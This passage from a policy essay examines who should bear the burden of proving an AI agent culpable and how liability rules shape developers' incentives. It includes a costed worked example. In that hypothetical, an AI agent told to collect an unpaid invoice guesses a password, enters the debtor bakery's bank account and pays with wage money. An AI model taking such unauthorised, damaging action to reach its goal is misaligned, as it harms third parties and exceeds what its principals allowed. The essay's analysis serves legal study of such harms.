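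According to *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), governments will probably need policies on AI consciousness before scientists agree about it. Until scientists agree, a regulator that withdraws a dangerous model could keep a copy of its weights instead of deleting them. If the copy is secure, this protects the public as well as deletion would, and a mistake could still be corrected.

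### Who should have to prove it?

The judges in *M'Naghten's Case* told jurors to presume that every defendant is sane. This makes sense for adults, but the reasons for it don't apply to AI agents. Most adults are sane, so the presumption is usually right, but nobody knows what proportion of AI agents can recognise moral reasons, or whether any can. A defendant and his doctors can also usually supply evidence about his mind more easily than a prosecutor can, whereas the contest agent's account of itself is unreliable, and the company that holds the other evidence may want the agent to take the blame.

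The presumption also saves time, since almost every trial would otherwise include a pointless inquiry into the defendant's sanity. With AI agents, however, investigators could test a model once and reuse much of the evidence in cases involving any of its copies. Finally, presuming that adults can answer for themselves is a way of respecting them, but we don't yet know whether an AI agent can be owed such respect.

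One might reply that we can't prove that other people have minds either. Vilhauer answers a similar objection to his own standard by saying that morality may depend on relations with other people, in which case it already assumes that they exist. Acting on a general doubt about other minds would mean giving up morality, but we can doubt whether one program has a mind without changing how we treat each other.

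Caruso's principle is a better default. Anyone who wants a court to treat an AI agent as culpable should have to prove that the agent has the necessary capacities, much as prosecutors in New South Wales must prove that an eleven-year-old knew an act was wrong. This burden would sometimes fall on a prosecutor and sometimes on a developer hoping to share the blame.

The developer should also have to hand over logs and let investigators test the model, because nobody else can supply this evidence. If the developer refuses, a court could reasonably presume that it was careless. The court should not presume that the agent was culpable, because the developer's refusal is not evidence about the agent's mind.

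### What each rule rewards

Rules also affect what people do before anyone goes to court. Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, warns that a proposal to convict repeat offenders on weaker evidence would give the police more reason to blame past offenders for unsolved crimes. Likewise, if courts could easily hold AI agents culpable, developers would have more reason to blame their agents, and investigators might stop looking for human mistakes.

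Under the opposite rule, a developer escapes liability whenever nobody can establish what its agent knew, so it can save money by keeping fewer logs. A comment on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post about the Hugging Face break-in, describes a similar problem with negligence. A company may prefer not to test its model, because finding a danger and releasing the model anyway would create evidence against the company. To treat the lack of testing as careless, a court would need some standard for how much testing is enough.

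### Four rules and an unpaid invoice

Suppose an accountancy firm rents an AI agent and tells it to get a bakery chain to pay an unpaid invoice by Friday. The agent guesses a password, gets into the bakery's bank account and pays the invoice with money meant for wages. The staff walk out, and the bakery loses £600,000.

The developer could have blocked the agent from outside accounts for £40,000 a year. The block would have cut the yearly chance of a £600,000 loss from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, reducing the expected loss from £60,000 to £12,000 a year. That reduction of £48,000 is more than the block costs, so the block is worth installing.

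Whether the developer installs the block depends on the liability rule. In this example, a developer who installs it counts as careful. If the developer doesn't, the bakery has a 40 per cent chance of proving human fault, because the records are poor. If the court may judge by observable proxies, such as what the agent pursued and predicted, the bakery's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent. Under the last rule, the court assigns 30 per cent of the responsibility to the agent, which owns nothing, and makes the developer pay the remaining 70 per cent without proof of fault.

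| Rule | Who bears the £600,000 loss | Developer's expected yearly cost without the block | With the block | Does it install the block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the agent and make the developer strictly liable | The developer | £60,000 | £52,000 | Yes |
| Require human fault | The developer if the bakery proves fault, otherwise the bakery | £24,000 | £40,000 | No |
| Judge by observable proxies | The developer if the proxies count against it, otherwise the bakery | £48,000 | £40,000 | Yes |
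| Assign partial responsibility to the agent | The developer pays £420,000 and the bakery loses £180,000 | £42,000 | £48,400 | No |

Strict liability works here because the developer bears the whole loss and so has reason to prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper. But a developer that has installed the block must still pay for the remaining accidents. If it earned only £45,000 a year from the agent and couldn't raise its price, it would withdraw the agent even if customers gained far more than that. The rule also doesn't deter the accountancy firm, whose instructions may have been reckless, unless the developer can recover money from careless users. And if the agent was itself culpable, the rule exempts it from responsibility.

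Requiring fault is fairer to careful developers, and it deters the accountancy firm as well. However, the bakery bears the loss whenever it can't prove fault, and the developer saves £16,000 a year by leaving out the block. The developer also has a reason to keep poor records. If better records doubled the bakery's chance of proving fault to 80 per cent, the developer would find it cheaper to install the block, and its yearly cost would rise from £24,000 to £40,000.

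Judging by proxies gives developers a reason to build agents that record fewer warnings. If having fewer warnings on record cut the bakery's chance of winning to 50 per cent, the developer's expected cost without the block would drop to £30,000, and the developer would leave the block out. A court may also judge a developer harshly because its agent recorded dangers that a less careful competitor's agent never detected.

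*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) defends legal personhood for AI as a precaution that doesn't require settling whether AI systems are conscious. In the bakery case, partial responsibility leaves the victim to bear the agent's share and reduces the developer's liability enough to make the block a bad investment, even though it may look like a reasonable compromise. If the developer had to insure the agent's share, the bakery would recover everything, but the developer would pay for it through its premiums, much as under strict liability. If the agent's share just reflects a 30 per cent chance that it was fully culpable, the rule also confuses doubt about responsibility with partial responsibility.

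A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggests instead making the model bear its share by banning it temporarily and requiring its developer to show that it has become safer. Lost sales would deter the developer. But the ban would not help the bakery and, like any withdrawal of a model, would hurt unrelated users.

If good records gave the bakery a 90 per cent chance of proving fault, the developer's expected cost without the block would be £54,000, and it would install the block under the fault rule too. Strict liability's advantage in deterring developers therefore shrinks as it becomes easier to find out what they did.
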